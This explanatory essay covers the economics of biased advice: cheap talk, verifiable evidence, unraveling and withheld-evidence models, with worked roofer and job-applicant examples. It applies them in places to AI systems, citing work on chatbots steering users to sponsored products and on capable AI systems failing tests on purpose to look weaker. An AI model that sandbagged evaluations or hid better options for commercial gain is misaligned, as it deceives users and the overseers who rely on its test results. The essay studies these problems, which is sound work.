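# Verifiable evidence and partial checking as remedies for biased expert advice

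## Why does biased advice lose its value, and what counts as checkable evidence?

Biased expert advice is a standard problem in economics and game theory. One person knows something, another has to act on it, and the two want slightly different actions. Suppose a roofer inspects a homeowner's leaking roof and learns what share of it needs replacing. The homeowner has only his word for it. He earns more from a bigger job, so he would like her to replace somewhat more than the damage requires. She knows this about roofers and discounts what he tells her, and some of what he knows never reaches her.

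Chatbot users can be in the same position as the homeowner. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied what language models do when their company's advertising revenue conflicts with the user's interest. For instance, a sponsored product may cost more than an otherwise equal rival, and a user who asks what to buy may never learn that the cheaper one exists.

The roofer and the chatbot are *advisers*; the homeowner and the user are *receivers*. An adviser's *type* is all the relevant information that it holds privately. The roofer's type includes the state of the roof and which photographs he has on his phone. *Bias* is the gap between the action the adviser wants and the action best for the receiver. An *equilibrium* is a pair of habits, one for each side, where neither side would gain by changing its habit if the other kept its own. A receiver in equilibrium may be badly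 informed, but she isn't systematically fooled, because she knows how each type of adviser behaves and interprets the message accordingly. *Commitment* is the receiver's ability to decide in advance how she will check and respond, and then stick to it. A homeowner who announces that she will pay an inspector to review every quote above $10,000 has commitment only if she still pays once she has come to expect honest quotes.

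### What talk alone can carry

Economists call messages *cheap talk* when sending them does not directly affect the sender's payoff and the receiver cannot check them. The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In its simplest version, the fact is a number ω between 0 and 1, here the share of the roof that needs replacing. Before the receiver hears anything, she thinks every value is equally likely. She then picks an action a, the share she will replace. Her loss is (a − ω)², so she wants to match the damage exactly. The adviser's loss is (a − ω − b)², so whatever the damage, he wants her to replace b more than she needs to, and she knows b.

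Exact reports cannot stay credible in this setting. If she believed whatever number he gave, then with b = 0.04 and half the roof damaged, he would say 0.54 and get what he wants. If she learned to subtract 0.04, he would say 0.58. The lecturer in a Fall 2025 course on MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of an economic adviser who always prefers lower interest rates but, instead of admitting it, says that inflation is not really a problem.

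Vague reports can remain credible. Suppose the roofer says only "small job" or "big job", and switches from one to the other at some threshold t. When she hears "small", she replaces t/2, the middle of the range from 0 to t, and when she hears "big", she replaces (1 + t)/2. At the threshold he must be indifferent between the two reports, so his ideal action, t + b, must lie halfway between her two responses. This gives t = 1/2 − 2b.

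With b = 0.12, the threshold is 0.26, and she replaces 13% of the roof if the roofer says "small" and 63% if he says "big". If he finds 20% damage, he wants her to replace 32%. Saying "small" leads her to replace 19 percentage points less than that, and saying "big" leads her to replace 31 points more, so he truthfully says "small", even though he would exaggerate slightly if he could.

The same reasoning applies at every boundary when there are more than two messages. Each interval has to be longer than the one below it by exactly 4b, or the adviser at the boundary would lean upward. If the shortest interval has length ℓ, then N intervals together have length Nℓ + 2N(N − 1)b, and this total must equal 1. Since ℓ has to be positive, N intervals are possible only when

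2N(N − 1)b < 1.

The most informative equilibrium uses the largest N that passes this test. (Sobel and Crawford proved that such interval equilibria exist under much more general assumptions; Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found errors in that proof and repaired it, and the theorem stands.) Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, computed the exact intervals for several levels of bias:

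| Bias b | Largest N | Where the intervals divide | Receiver's possible actions | Receiver's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010, 0.180, 0.510 | 0.005, 0.095, 0.345, 0.755 | 0.0132 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 0.007, 0.180, 0.673 | 0.0263 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260 | 0.130, 0.630 | 0.0352 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.500 | 0.0833 |

The number of intervals overstates how informative the advice is. At b = 0.04 there are four possible messages, but one covers only roofs with less than 1% damage, and another covers everything above 51%. The average squared error of 0.0132 corresponds to a typical error of about 11 percentage points, nearly three times the bias. If the homeowner had let the roofer decide, she would have been off by at most 4 points. Most of her loss comes from the vague messages that the bias leads to, and only a little comes directly from the bias.

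The adviser loses too: at b = 0.04 his average loss is 0.0148, against 0.0016 if she learned the truth every time. Before he climbs the ladder, he would gladly promise to report exactly what he finds. But once he has seen the roof, the promise is worth nothing unless something holds him to it. Hasani Balyani and colleagues make a similar point about language models, which usually give advice after they have seen the relevant input and cannot bind themselves to a reporting rule that an outsider could verify.

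These figures are also a best case, because they assume the equilibrium with the most intervals, and nothing guarantees that a real roofer and homeowner will reach it. Whatever the bias, there is always an equilibrium in which the roofer's advice is uninformative and the homeowner ignores it, since the roofer has no reason to inform someone who isn't listening. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under some further assumptions, both sides do better on average in the equilibrium with the most intervals, and that the receiver, here the homeowner, does better still as the two sides' preferences become more similar.

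When the roofer's bias b is 1/4 or more, the only equilibrium is one in which the client ignores him. Both still want more work done on a bad roof than on a good one, but that agreement is not enough to make any of his statements believable.

Many advisers have even less in common with the people they advise, because they want the same decision whatever the facts. A job applicant wants the job whether or not she can do it, and a lawyer wants a favorable ruling whatever the client did. If one claim gave applicants a better chance of being hired than another, every applicant, good or bad, would make it, and the employer would learn nothing. Talk alone therefore conveys nothing about a single quantity, such as ability, when it comes from such an adviser. In their survey *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025) say that a main reason to study evidence is that, in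 much of commercial and legal life, what speakers want does not depend on the truth.

The benchmark also favors the receiver by assuming that she knows the bias, b. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) uses the same squared losses for AI systems but allows both the size and the direction of the bias to be unknown to the person who deploys the system. Most people who take advice from an AI system are closer to this second position.

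### Messages that only some advisers can send

According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, theorists who write about communication between people with different aims mostly assume one of two extremes. Either the adviser can say anything, as above, or the adviser can withhold information but cannot lie. The second assumption is about which messages are available to whom, not about the adviser's character.

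Ben-Porath and colleagues model evidence by giving each type t of adviser a set M(t) of messages it can send. When the receiver gets a message m, she can rule out every type whose set does not contain m, without knowing what the adviser wants. In pure cheap talk, every type has the same set, so she can't rule out any type this way. *Hard evidence* is a message that only some types can send.

Their example is a person who may or may not be able to play the piano. A pianist can play a classical sonata or bang on the keys at random, but a non-pianist can only bang. A sonata therefore proves that the player is a pianist, while banging proves nothing because either could have produced it.

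So the pianist can prove that she can play, but the non-pianist has no way to prove that he can't. Most real evidence is similar, in that someone who has it can pretend not to, but someone who lacks it can't pretend to have it. A roofer who finds a rotten beam can photograph it. If he would rather not mention the beam, perhaps because his own firm fitted it, he can withhold the photograph and look exactly like a roofer who found nothing.

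Bergemann and colleagues base their account of AI systems on the same asymmetry. A capable system can fail a test on purpose to pass for a weaker one, but a weak system cannot pass a test that is beyond it. They describe this evidence as certificates that an agent can withhold but cannot counterfeit. A good score on a well-designed test therefore shows that the system is capable, but a bad score could come from either kind of system.

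Whether something counts as hard evidence depends on whether other types of sender could have produced it too, which is how forgery enters the model. Ben-Porath and colleagues point out that a deed with someone's name on it proves that the person has either owned a house or obtained a forged document. If forgeries are easy to get, nearly anyone can present a deed, so it proves almost nothing.

Much of what a language model writes does not meet that standard. A model can give a confident explanation whether or not it knows the answer, and it can cite an article that does not exist without being caught until somebody looks it up. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) classes ordinary conversation with a chatbot, in which the user sets few standards for sources or verification, as cheap talk and places it at the bottom of its scale of trustworthiness, below disclosure that the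 user can verify.

### When there is time for only one piece

It also matters how much of the evidence the adviser can show. Suppose there are two kinds of music and four types of player: one who plays nothing, one who plays only classical, one who plays only blues, and one who plays both. If there is time for only one piece, the player who can play both cannot prove it. If she plays a classical piece, the listener learns that she plays classical but not whether she also plays blues, and the same problem arises if she plays blues instead.

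Theorists call an evidence structure *normal* when every type has a single message that proves as much as all its messages together, so this problem never arises. Formally, each type t must have a message in M(t) that another type can send only if it can also send every other message in M(t). The first piano example is normal, because the sonata proves everything the pianist could prove. The second is not normal, though only the most skilled of the four types lacks such a message.

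Normality is a reasonable assumption when showing evidence is quick and free, since an adviser who can hand over the whole file can treat it as one message. When the assumption fails, the reason is usually a shortage of time or attention. If a receiver can read only one page of a thousand-page file, her adviser is in the same position as the player with two kinds of music. He may have a complete case and still be unable to distinguish himself from someone who has only one good page. This hurts the receiver too, because she can't tell from that page which kind of adviser she has.

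### Evidence shown and evidence taken

In all these examples the adviser controls the evidence, an arrangement economists call *disclosure*. The receiver can reward him for showing it or draw unfavorable conclusions when he doesn't, but she cannot take it from him. Under *verification*, she gets the evidence without his consent, as when the homeowner sends up her own inspector. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe this change as a reversal of property rights over the evidence. When an AI system shows a user the output of a successful software test, she is relying on disclosure. She is verifying if she picks the tests and runs them on her own machine.

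Under disclosure, the adviser may leave out evidence, so the receiver has to decide what to infer from his silence. Under verification, he cannot hide anything she chooses to check, but checking uses her resources. If it didn't, she would check everything and would hardly need an adviser. She therefore has to decide where to check and how often, and she may not check at all once she expects to find that he told the truth.

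Some procedures fall between checking by the receiver and presentation of evidence by the adviser, as when the receiver names a document and the adviser has to produce it. Ben-Porath and colleagues note that a well-known model of a receiver who checks one of several claims works equally well as a model of an adviser who presents one piece of evidence on request.

Without evidence, the formula above strictly limits what a receiver can learn. But if the adviser can prove any true statement, and the receiver assumes the worst about whatever he leaves unproved, then in the standard case he will reveal everything. Most advice falls between these two cases. The adviser can prove only some things, the receiver has time to read only a few pages or money for only a few checks, and the adviser may know vastly more than she does. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) considers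 the extreme case, in which an artificial superintelligence knows the correct answer without effort and has to convince a human who does not know it. The human cannot hope to check everything, so the question is how much she must be able to check, and who must choose what she checks, for the rest of what she hears to be worth believing.

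## When does the ability to prove claims make an adviser reveal everything?

A seller offers a closed box of apples. Buyers can tell from its size that it holds at most 100, but only the seller knows the number. He can print any true statement on the label or leave it blank, and buyers can count the apples later and hold him to what he wrote. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, used this example to show that the seller gains nothing by being vague. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If the label is blank, they should conclude that the box is empty.

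Economists call this argument *unraveling*. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) reached the same conclusion about a salesman who can hide data about his product but cannot misreport it. The result doesn't depend on competition or repeat business. Grossman chose a monopolist who will never see the buyer again because that seller has the most to gain from misleading her.

### The proof, from the best type down

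Suppose a job applicant's productivity is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, each equally likely, and the employer pays a wage equal to her best estimate of it. The applicant wants the highest possible wage, and he can prove any true statement about his productivity for free. If nobody proved anything, everyone would earn 3. Ben-Porath and colleagues show why applicants would not all stay silent.

We start with the applicant whose productivity is 5. In any equilibrium he earns exactly 5, because the employer never pays more than that, and he would prove his productivity if his message earned him less. No weaker applicant is able to send the same message, because one who could would do so, and the message would then earn less than 5.

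The applicant whose productivity is 4 then earns 4. The employer can infer from his message that he is not a 5, so she pays him at most 4, and if she paid less, he would prove that he is a 4. The same reasoning applies to 3 and then to 2. That leaves only the applicant whose productivity is 1, so the employer can identify him and pays him 1.

Milgrom proves this in one step. Every applicant earns at least his productivity, since he could always prove what it is. The employer is right on average, so the average wage equals the average productivity, 3. Since no wage is below productivity, each wage must equal the applicant's productivity.

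Teachers often present unraveling as a sequence of events. Jiang's *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides from Duke University, gives the example of a firm whose value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The market first prices a silent firm at 1/2, so firms worth more than that disclose. The price of a silent firm then falls to 1/4, then to 1/8, and eventually to zero. The proof doesn't require these rounds to happen, because in equilibrium the firm and the market have already followed the reasoning to its end.

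### Skeptical beliefs

The argument so far rules out every outcome except full revelation, but we still need to show that full revelation is an equilibrium. Suppose the employer holds a *skeptical belief*, meaning that he always assumes the lowest productivity consistent with what the applicant has proved. An applicant whose productivity is 4 then earns 1 if he says nothing, 3 if he proves "at least 3", and 4 if he proves "at least 4". He cannot rule out 4, because it is true, so he cannot earn more than 4. He therefore does best by ruling out everything below his true productivity, which makes the employer's pessimistic guess correct.

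No applicant is underpaid in this equilibrium, because the employer's harshness affects pay only for messages that applicants avoid sending. She also cannot be more generous, because if she paid more for a message than the productivity of the weakest applicant who could send it, that applicant would send it and be overpaid.

The applicant needs little evidence for full revelation, only the ability to either prove his exact productivity or stay silent. Full revelation is also an equilibrium if he can prove only lower bounds, because an applicant who wants to look productive has no need to prove an upper bound. *Hotelling Lectures* (Lipman, 2023) gives the example of someone with $20 in his pocket, who can prove that he has at least $10 by showing it but can never prove that he has no more hidden.

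### Why the size of the bias drops out

The applicant wants as high a wage as possible, whereas the roofer in the cheap-talk model wants the homeowner to replace only b more of the roof than the damage ω requires. Suppose he can now photograph the damage, and she assumes the least damage that he has not ruled out. He cannot rule out the true damage, so she never replaces more than ω. Because he wants her to replace ω + b, his best option is to get her to replace ω, which he does by proving that the damage is at least ω.

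Neither her rule nor his choice depends on the bias b. Both are the same whether b is 0.04 or 10, and she does not need to know its value.

If the roofer can prove the exact damage, there is also no equilibrium in which he reveals less. Suppose that roofers who found 40% damage and roofers who found 60% sent the same message. The homeowner would replace an amount in between, and a roofer who found 60% would do better by proving it. In any group that sends the same message, the roofer who found the most damage gains by proving it, however small his bias. Seidmann and Winter (1997), in *Strategic information transmission with verifiable messages*, proved that full revelation is the unique equilibrium outcome under conditions that cover all the preferences allowed in Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk.

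At b = 0.25, cheap talk conveys nothing, and the homeowner's average squared error is 0.083. Proof reduces her error to zero. The roofer also gains from proof and the homeowner's skepticism. His average loss falls from 0.146 to 0.0625, an improvement he could not get by promising an exact report.

Proof also rules out the equilibrium in which nobody listens. Milgrom points out that a buyer would act against her own interest by ignoring a precise, verified report, so a threat to ignore it is not credible.

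The evidence an adviser needs for full revelation depends on the direction of the bias. Mathis (2008), in *Full Revelation of Information in Sender-Receiver Games of Persuasion*, shows that an adviser biased upward must be able to prove "at least this much", and one biased downward must be able to prove "at most this much". Proving "at most" can be much harder. A few photographs establish that at least 30% of a roof is rotten, but a roofer whom an insurer pays to keep repairs small would have to prove that at most 30% is rotten, by showing that the other 70% is sound.

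When the bias is small, the ability to prove lower bounds makes full revelation an equilibrium but may not make it the only one. A roofer who wants just 4 percentage points extra may hesitate to prove "at least half" if the homeowner might respond by replacing the whole roof. In the squared-loss model, Mathis's theorem guarantees that every equilibrium is fully revealing if the adviser can prove a range that starts at the truth and ends less than 2b above it. For b = 0.04, that range is less than 8 points wide. An adviser with a large bias can be vaguer because the receiver is unlikely to do more than he wants.

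### What the argument assumes

The receiver has to know that the adviser holds the evidence, because silence looks bad only if the adviser could have disclosed something. Milgrom acknowledges that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". If some advisers have no evidence and cannot prove that they have none, a silent adviser may be one of them, and unraveling stops partway.

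Proof must also be free or nearly free. A small cost does not prevent full revelation if every adviser still gains by paying it. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), full revelation is an equilibrium only if practically no adviser would do better by withholding proof and letting the receiver assume he is the worst type.

False proof has to be impossible. If every applicant could forge a certificate reading "5", certificates would be cheap talk again. Grossman justifies the assumption by supposing that sellers guarantee their statements and that a third party can check them at negligible cost. A statement of a diamond's weight meets these conditions, but a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world does not, because nobody could say what evidence would prove or disprove it. The doctor could describe his research on ulcers in detail, but Grossman remarks that the patient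 might need four years of medical school to follow it.

This third assumption is the most troublesome when the adviser knows far more than the receiver. The theorem covers facts that the receiver can check once the adviser points them out, but not facts that he can establish only through an argument she can't follow, even if the argument is correct.

The employer must also draw the skeptical inference from silence. If she naively paid 3 to every silent applicant, those with productivity 4 or 5 would prove it, while those with 1 or 2 would stay silent and be overpaid. Experiments have to test whether people are skeptical enough.

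When these conditions hold, a law against lying is enough to bring about full disclosure. Grossman wrote partly in response to proposals to force sellers to disclose particular facts. In his model, such a law would add nothing because sellers already disclose them.

### When the adviser's lean varies or is unknown

The remaining assumption is that the receiver knows which way the adviser is biased, but the direction of the bias may depend on the facts. Mathis describes a patient who asks a doctor for a diagnosis before authorizing surgery. Both want more extensive surgery the worse the patient's condition is. But the doctor would do less than the patient wants if the patient is fairly healthy, and more if the patient is seriously ill. They agree at some point in between.

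Skepticism still works here, but the worst case is now in the middle, so the patient assumes a condition as close to the point of agreement as the evidence allows. Doctors then want to prove how healthy a healthy patient is, or how sick a very sick one is. Seidmann and Winter's theorem, as Mathis restates it, covers both this pattern and a bias that always points the same way.

If the adviser is instead pulled toward the middle, full revelation is still an equilibrium, but so is silence. An extreme case is a roofer who wants half the roof replaced whatever the damage. If the homeowner always assumes the damage is as far from one half as his evidence allows, the roofer cannot gain by being vague. But if he never proves anything, she replaces half, which is her best guess and exactly what he wants.

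Mathis credits Giovannoni and Seidmann with showing that, if the adviser can prove any true statement, a fully revealing equilibrium exists exactly when no two types each want the receiver to mistake them for the other. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) gives an abstract example that could describe a surgeon who likes to operate on healthy patients, because they are easy cases, and prefers to avoid sick ones, because they might die. The patient wants surgery only if she is sick. If she responds to silence by having the operation, the surgeon keeps quiet when she is healthy, and if she responds by refusing it, he keeps quiet when she is sick. No equilibrium comes close to full revelation, even though the surgeon could prove the patient's exact condition for free.

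The same difficulty arises when the adviser's bias is unknown. Suppose the homeowner can't tell whether the roofer earns more from big jobs or is paid by an insurer to keep jobs small. If she takes silence to mean little damage, a roofer paid by the insurer will hide serious damage, and if she takes it to mean serious damage, a roofer who profits from big jobs will hide that the roof is sound. Neither interpretation of silence makes both kinds of roofer reveal what they know.

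A simple case shows the size of the loss. Suppose the roofer is equally likely to be one who wants as much of the roof replaced as possible or one from the insurer who wants as little replaced as possible, and that either can prove the exact damage or stay silent. In equilibrium, the homeowner replaces half the roof when she hears nothing. The roofer who wants a big job proves any damage above one half and hides anything less, while the insurer's roofer does the reverse. She learns the exact damage half the time and otherwise learns nothing, because a silent roofer is as likely to be hiding a sound roof as a ruined one. Her average squared error is 0.042, half of what it would be with no advice.

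In Bergemann and colleagues' model of AI systems, both the size and the direction of the bias are unknown. The ability to prove claims ensures full disclosure when only the size is unknown, but not when the direction is unknown too.

### When the receiver can only accept or reject

Unraveling also requires that a slightly better impression earn the adviser a slightly better response. Many decisions don't work like this. For example, an employer with a fixed salary to offer can only hire the applicant or turn him away.

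Suppose the five productivities are the same as before, but the wage is fixed at 2.5. If the employer is skeptical, applicants with productivity 3, 4 or 5 prove it and she hires only them. But Ben-Porath and colleagues point out that there is another equilibrium when the average applicant is worth hiring. Nobody proves anything, and she hires everyone because the average productivity of 3 exceeds the wage. The best applicant could prove that his productivity is 5, but he would gain nothing because he is hired anyway.

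If the wage is 3.5, the average applicant is not worth hiring, and an employer who learned nothing would turn everyone away. Applicants can still withhold information. Suppose everyone except the weakest proves "at least 2" and nothing more. Their average is exactly 3.5, so the employer is willing to hire them all. She would reject an applicant who proved only "at least 3", because she would assume he was a 3, but nobody has a reason to send that message when proving "at least 2" is enough to be hired.

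| Fixed wage | What applicants prove | Whom the employer hires | Her average profit per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | exact productivity | 3, 4, 5 | 0.9 |
| 2.5 | nothing | everyone | 0.5 |
| 3.5 | exact productivity | 4, 5 | 0.4 |
| 3.5 | "at least 2", except the weakest | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 |

In the last row, the applicants present only true evidence, but the employer earns no more than if she had hired nobody.

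In *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, Titova and Zhang (2025) study the case where the receiver has finitely many actions and the adviser always prefers higher ones. They show that any rule assigning one action to each type is an equilibrium outcome if it meets two conditions: each type does at least as well as it would by proving everything, and each action is the receiver's best choice given the types assigned to it. All four rows of the table meet both conditions.

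They then compare these outcomes with what the adviser could get if he could commit to a disclosure rule before learning the facts. That is the most he can achieve, because he would choose the rule that suits him best. When the receiver has two actions and the adviser's type varies continuously, he reaches this limit in some equilibrium. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026) give an example in *Withholding Verifiable Information*. Quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the buyer wants the product only if its expected quality is at least 3/4. In the seller's best equilibrium, every seller with quality above 1/2 sends the same message. Expected quality is then exactly 3/4, so the buyer accepts, and the seller makes twice as many sales as he would if the buyer knew the truth.

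Having only a few possible types can protect the receiver. Titova and Zhang discuss a prosecutor who wants a conviction whatever the facts, and a judge who convicts if guilt is more likely than not. Thirty percent of defendants are guilty. If the prosecutor could commit in advance to a rule for what he discloses, he would get convictions for all the guilty and three in seven of the innocent, 60% of defendants altogether. Without commitment, he would use the more damaging message against every innocent defendant, so the judge would stop believing it and convict only the guilty. This protection disappears as the number of types grows and each becomes less likely.

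### How wide the range of outcomes is

Proof may also fail to benefit the adviser when the receiver has more than two actions. Ali and colleagues study cases in which the receiver can respond as finely as she likes and uses that freedom to take all the adviser's gains. For example, suppose the adviser is a buyer who privately knows what a product is worth to her, and the receiver is the seller. If the buyer proves that the product is worth $80 to her, the seller will charge her $80.

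Their main theorem concerns advisers who never gain by proving everything. If an outside source gave the receiver information about the adviser's type, the two sides could reach various pairs of average payoffs, depending on how the source worked. If every message has a worst-case type and some continuity conditions hold, then for any such pair the disclosure game has an equilibrium with payoffs as close to it as one likes.

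Suppose the buyer's valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and the product costs nothing to make. A seller who knows only this charges 1/2 and earns 0.25 on average, while a seller who knows the exact valuation earns 0.5 on average. Every average profit between the two is possible, at least approximately, and when it is 0.25, the buyer's average gain can be anything from 0 to 0.25. The theorem does not apply to the sellers in Grossman's and Milgrom's models, because a seller with a good product gains by proving its quality.

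A receiver can't count on learning the truth just because full revelation is an equilibrium. In the settings studied by Titova and Zhang and by Shishkin and colleagues, full revelation is always an equilibrium and is the best one for her. But it also gives the adviser his lowest equilibrium payoff, so he will steer away from it if he has any influence over which equilibrium they reach. Shishkin and colleagues find that the same environment can support full revelation, the adviser's favorite equilibrium, and equilibria that give him every payoff in between.

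Theorists also can't easily dismiss the bad equilibria as implausible. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) proposes rejecting an equilibrium if some group of types could jointly announce a different way of reporting that would benefit all of them once the receiver understood who had joined. The equilibrium in which the employer hires everyone without proof passes this test, because every applicant already has the job and nobody could gain.

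The employer could try to change what applicants expect. If they believe she will reject anyone who proves nothing, the good ones will bring proof. Only the bad ones will then stay silent, so rejecting silent applicants will be in her interest. This change is hard to bring about because, while everyone is still silent, the average applicant is worth hiring, and each rejection costs her 0.5 in expected profit at a wage of 2.5.

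She could also respond with more than a decision to hire or reject. In the example with a wage of 2.5, a small bonus for new hires who document their productivity would lead applicants with productivity 3, 4 or 5 to prove it. Only those with productivity 1 or 2 would remain silent. Their average is 1.5, which is below the wage, so she would no longer want to hire them.

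## What happens when the receiver cannot tell whether evidence was withheld?

Suppose some job applicants have taken a test that measures their productivity exactly, and others haven't. Those who took it can show the employer their result, but those who didn't can't prove that they didn't take it, so the employer can no longer assume the worst about everyone who stays silent.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argued that managers sometimes keep earnings forecasts to themselves because investors may not know whether a silent manager has one. If investors did know, then by the unraveling argument managers would publish every forecast, since publishing would change the firm's share price but not its later earnings. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, corrected Dye's analysis. Theorists now use the term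 *Dye evidence* for evidence that the sender may or may not have.

### Where unraveling stops

Let q be the probability that an applicant has a result, and suppose that having one is unrelated to his productivity v. The employer pays each applicant her best estimate of v. Write v* for the wage of an applicant who shows nothing. An applicant whose result is above v* gains by showing it, and one whose result is below v* gains by hiding it. The silent applicants are therefore everyone without a result and everyone with a result below v*, and their wage has to match their average productivity:

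v* = average of v among applicants who have no result or whose v is below v*.

Since v* appears on both sides, it isn't obvious that exactly one number satisfies the equation. To see why one does, consider whom the employer underpays and whom she overpays. Applicants without a result have the overall average productivity, μ, so she underpays them by μ − v* on average. She overpays applicants who hide a result, because they are worth less than v*. She is right on average about the silent group, so the two amounts must cancel:

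(1 − q)(μ − v*) = q × E[max(v* − v, 0)],

where E stands for the average over all levels of productivity. As v* rises, the left side shrinks and the right side grows. The left side is larger when v* is the lowest possible productivity, and the right side is larger when v* equals μ. They are therefore equal at exactly one value, which lies below μ. Jiang (2023), in *BA 932 Session 5 Verifiable Disclosure with Strategic Withholding*, presents this argument as two curves that cross once.

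Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives another proof that there is only one equilibrium. If there were two, every applicant would earn at least as much in the one with the higher v*, and some would earn more. But the average wage must equal the average productivity in both, so it can't be higher in one than in the other.

The employer assumes the pattern of hiding that gives silent applicants the lowest average productivity, though she can't assume that any one of them has the worst productivity. Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011), in *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, found that no other pattern of hiding would give the silent group a lower average than v*. The average would rise if applicants also hid some results above v* or showed some below it. Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Not Only What But also When*, extend this "minimum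 principle" to advisers who may learn two things at different times.

### How much information is lost

Suppose every productivity from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Then μ is 1/2, the average on the right side is v*²/2, and the equation becomes (1 − q)(1/2 − v*) = q v*²/2. Its solution is

v* = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)).

Applicants without a result contribute (1 − q)[1/12 + (1/2 − v*)²] to the employer's average squared error, and applicants who hide one contribute q v*³/3. The sum simplifies to v*²/3. If everyone with a result showed it, the error would be (1 − q)/12.

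| Probability q of having a result | Cutoff v* | Share of silent applicants who are hiding a result | Error when applicants hide bad results | Error when applicants show every result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0% | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% | 0.057 | 0.042 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% | 0.019 | 0.008 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% | 0.003 | 0.001 |

When a few applicants have no result and the employer can't tell which ones, many more can hide theirs. At q = 0.99, only 1% of applicants have no result, but 9% of the others hide theirs, so nine out of ten silent applicants are hiding a result. Even so, the employer's error is only about a thirtieth of what it would be with no information, because the hidden results all lie between 0 and 0.09, and a wage of 0.09 is close to right for all of them. Her error grows gradually as q falls, and at q = 0.5 it is still about 31% lower than with no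 information.

Most of the error comes from applicants who have no result to hide. At q = 0.9, they contribute 0.015 of the total error of 0.019, while applicants who hide results contribute 0.004. Applicants without a result would contribute only 0.008 if everyone were honest, but their share is higher because the employer now pays them 0.24 instead of 0.5. The average wage is 1/2 either way, so hiding results only moves money from people who never took the test to people who did badly on it.

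The employer also has to know q. If she thinks q is 0.5 when it is 0.9, she pays silent applicants 0.41, more applicants hide their results, and her error rises from 0.019 to 0.030.

The option to hide bad results can also change what people do before there are any results. Ben-Porath and colleagues give the example of a manager who cares only about the firm's share price before a project's outcome becomes public. One project is certain to be worth 4, and another is equally likely to be worth 6 or 0. If investors expected the safe project, they would price the firm at 4 when it disclosed nothing. The manager could then secretly choose the risky project, show the result if it was 6, and stay silent if it was 0. Investors therefore can't count on the manager choosing the safe project, although it is worth more on average. In the paper's model, such choices can destroy up to about half the value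 the firm could have had.

### When the adviser wants only a little more

The size of the adviser's bias matters here, although the unraveling argument did not depend on it. The roofer, for example, wants the homeowner to replace b more of the roof than the damage ω requires.

Suppose that with probability 0.9 the roofer has photographs that prove the damage. Otherwise he couldn't get onto the roof and knows no more than she does. If she replaces a share a₀ when he shows nothing, he will hide his photographs only when a₀ is closer to his ideal, ω + b, than ω is, which happens when the damage ω is between a₀ − 2b and a₀.

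With b = 0.04, a₀ is about 0.47, so the roofer hides damage between 39% and 47% and proves everything else. If he finds 10% damage, he wants her to replace 14%, so he would rather prove the 10% than have her replace 47%. Her average squared error is 0.0086, barely more than the 0.0083 with an honest roofer.

When the adviser's bias is small, he hides news that is only slightly disappointing. As his bias grows, he hides a wider range of damage, and the homeowner responds to silence by replacing less. Once b reaches about 0.12, he hides everything below 24%, including the worst news, as the applicant does. The homeowner's error is then 0.019.

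### When showing the evidence is costly

An adviser may also stay silent because proof is expensive. In Verrecchia's 1983 model, everyone knows the adviser has evidence, but showing it costs him c. The cost could be a certifier's fee, or the harm a firm suffers when its competitors read what it discloses.

Suppose every applicant has a test result and can pay c to show it. An applicant at the cutoff T is indifferent between showing his result and staying silent, so his wage minus the cost, T − c, must equal the average productivity of everyone below T. When all productivities from 0 to 1 are equally likely, that average is T/2, so T = 2c. If c is 0.12, applicants with results below 0.24 stay silent, and the employer pays each of them 0.12.

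The same applicants hide their results as under Dye evidence with q = 0.9, but the employer's error is now 0.0012, about a sixteenth as large. When the cost is the only reason for silence, she knows that every silent applicant is below 0.24. Under Dye evidence, a silent applicant may be anywhere between 0 and 1, because untested applicants are silent too. The harm from silence therefore depends heavily on who else is silent, as well as on how many applicants hide their results.

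Costs can also keep above-average results hidden, which never happens under Dye evidence because the cutoff is always below the average. If showing a result costs 0.3, applicants with results up to 0.6 stay silent, and if it costs 0.5 or more, nobody shows anything. Smith points out that some distributions can have several equilibria with different cutoffs. No applicant is worse off in the equilibrium with the highest cutoff, since the average wage is the same in all of them and fewer applicants pay to disclose.

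If applicants stay silent because showing their results costs money, the employer can reimburse them, and unraveling resumes. Reimbursement does nothing under Dye evidence, where showing a result is already free. She would instead have to pay a bonus of at least 0.5 for each result shown to persuade even the weakest applicants to show theirs.

Smith suggests how to tell which model fits a case. Firms often redact parts of contracts they must file with the US securities regulator. Investors know that the firm has the missing information, so the cost of disclosing it is the more likely explanation. Outsiders don't know when a drug company gets its trial results, and a monopoly may protect a successful drug from competitors, so Dye's model may fit better there.

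Earnings forecasts, which Dye set out to explain, are a harder case. Smith asks how a firm could have no worthwhile information about its own earnings. Smith also cites a 2020 finding by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma that models of voluntary disclosure can't explain why managers announce bad news as often as they do, which is often. Managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming or fear lawsuits if they keep quiet, and the basic models include neither motive.

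### Proving that there is nothing to show

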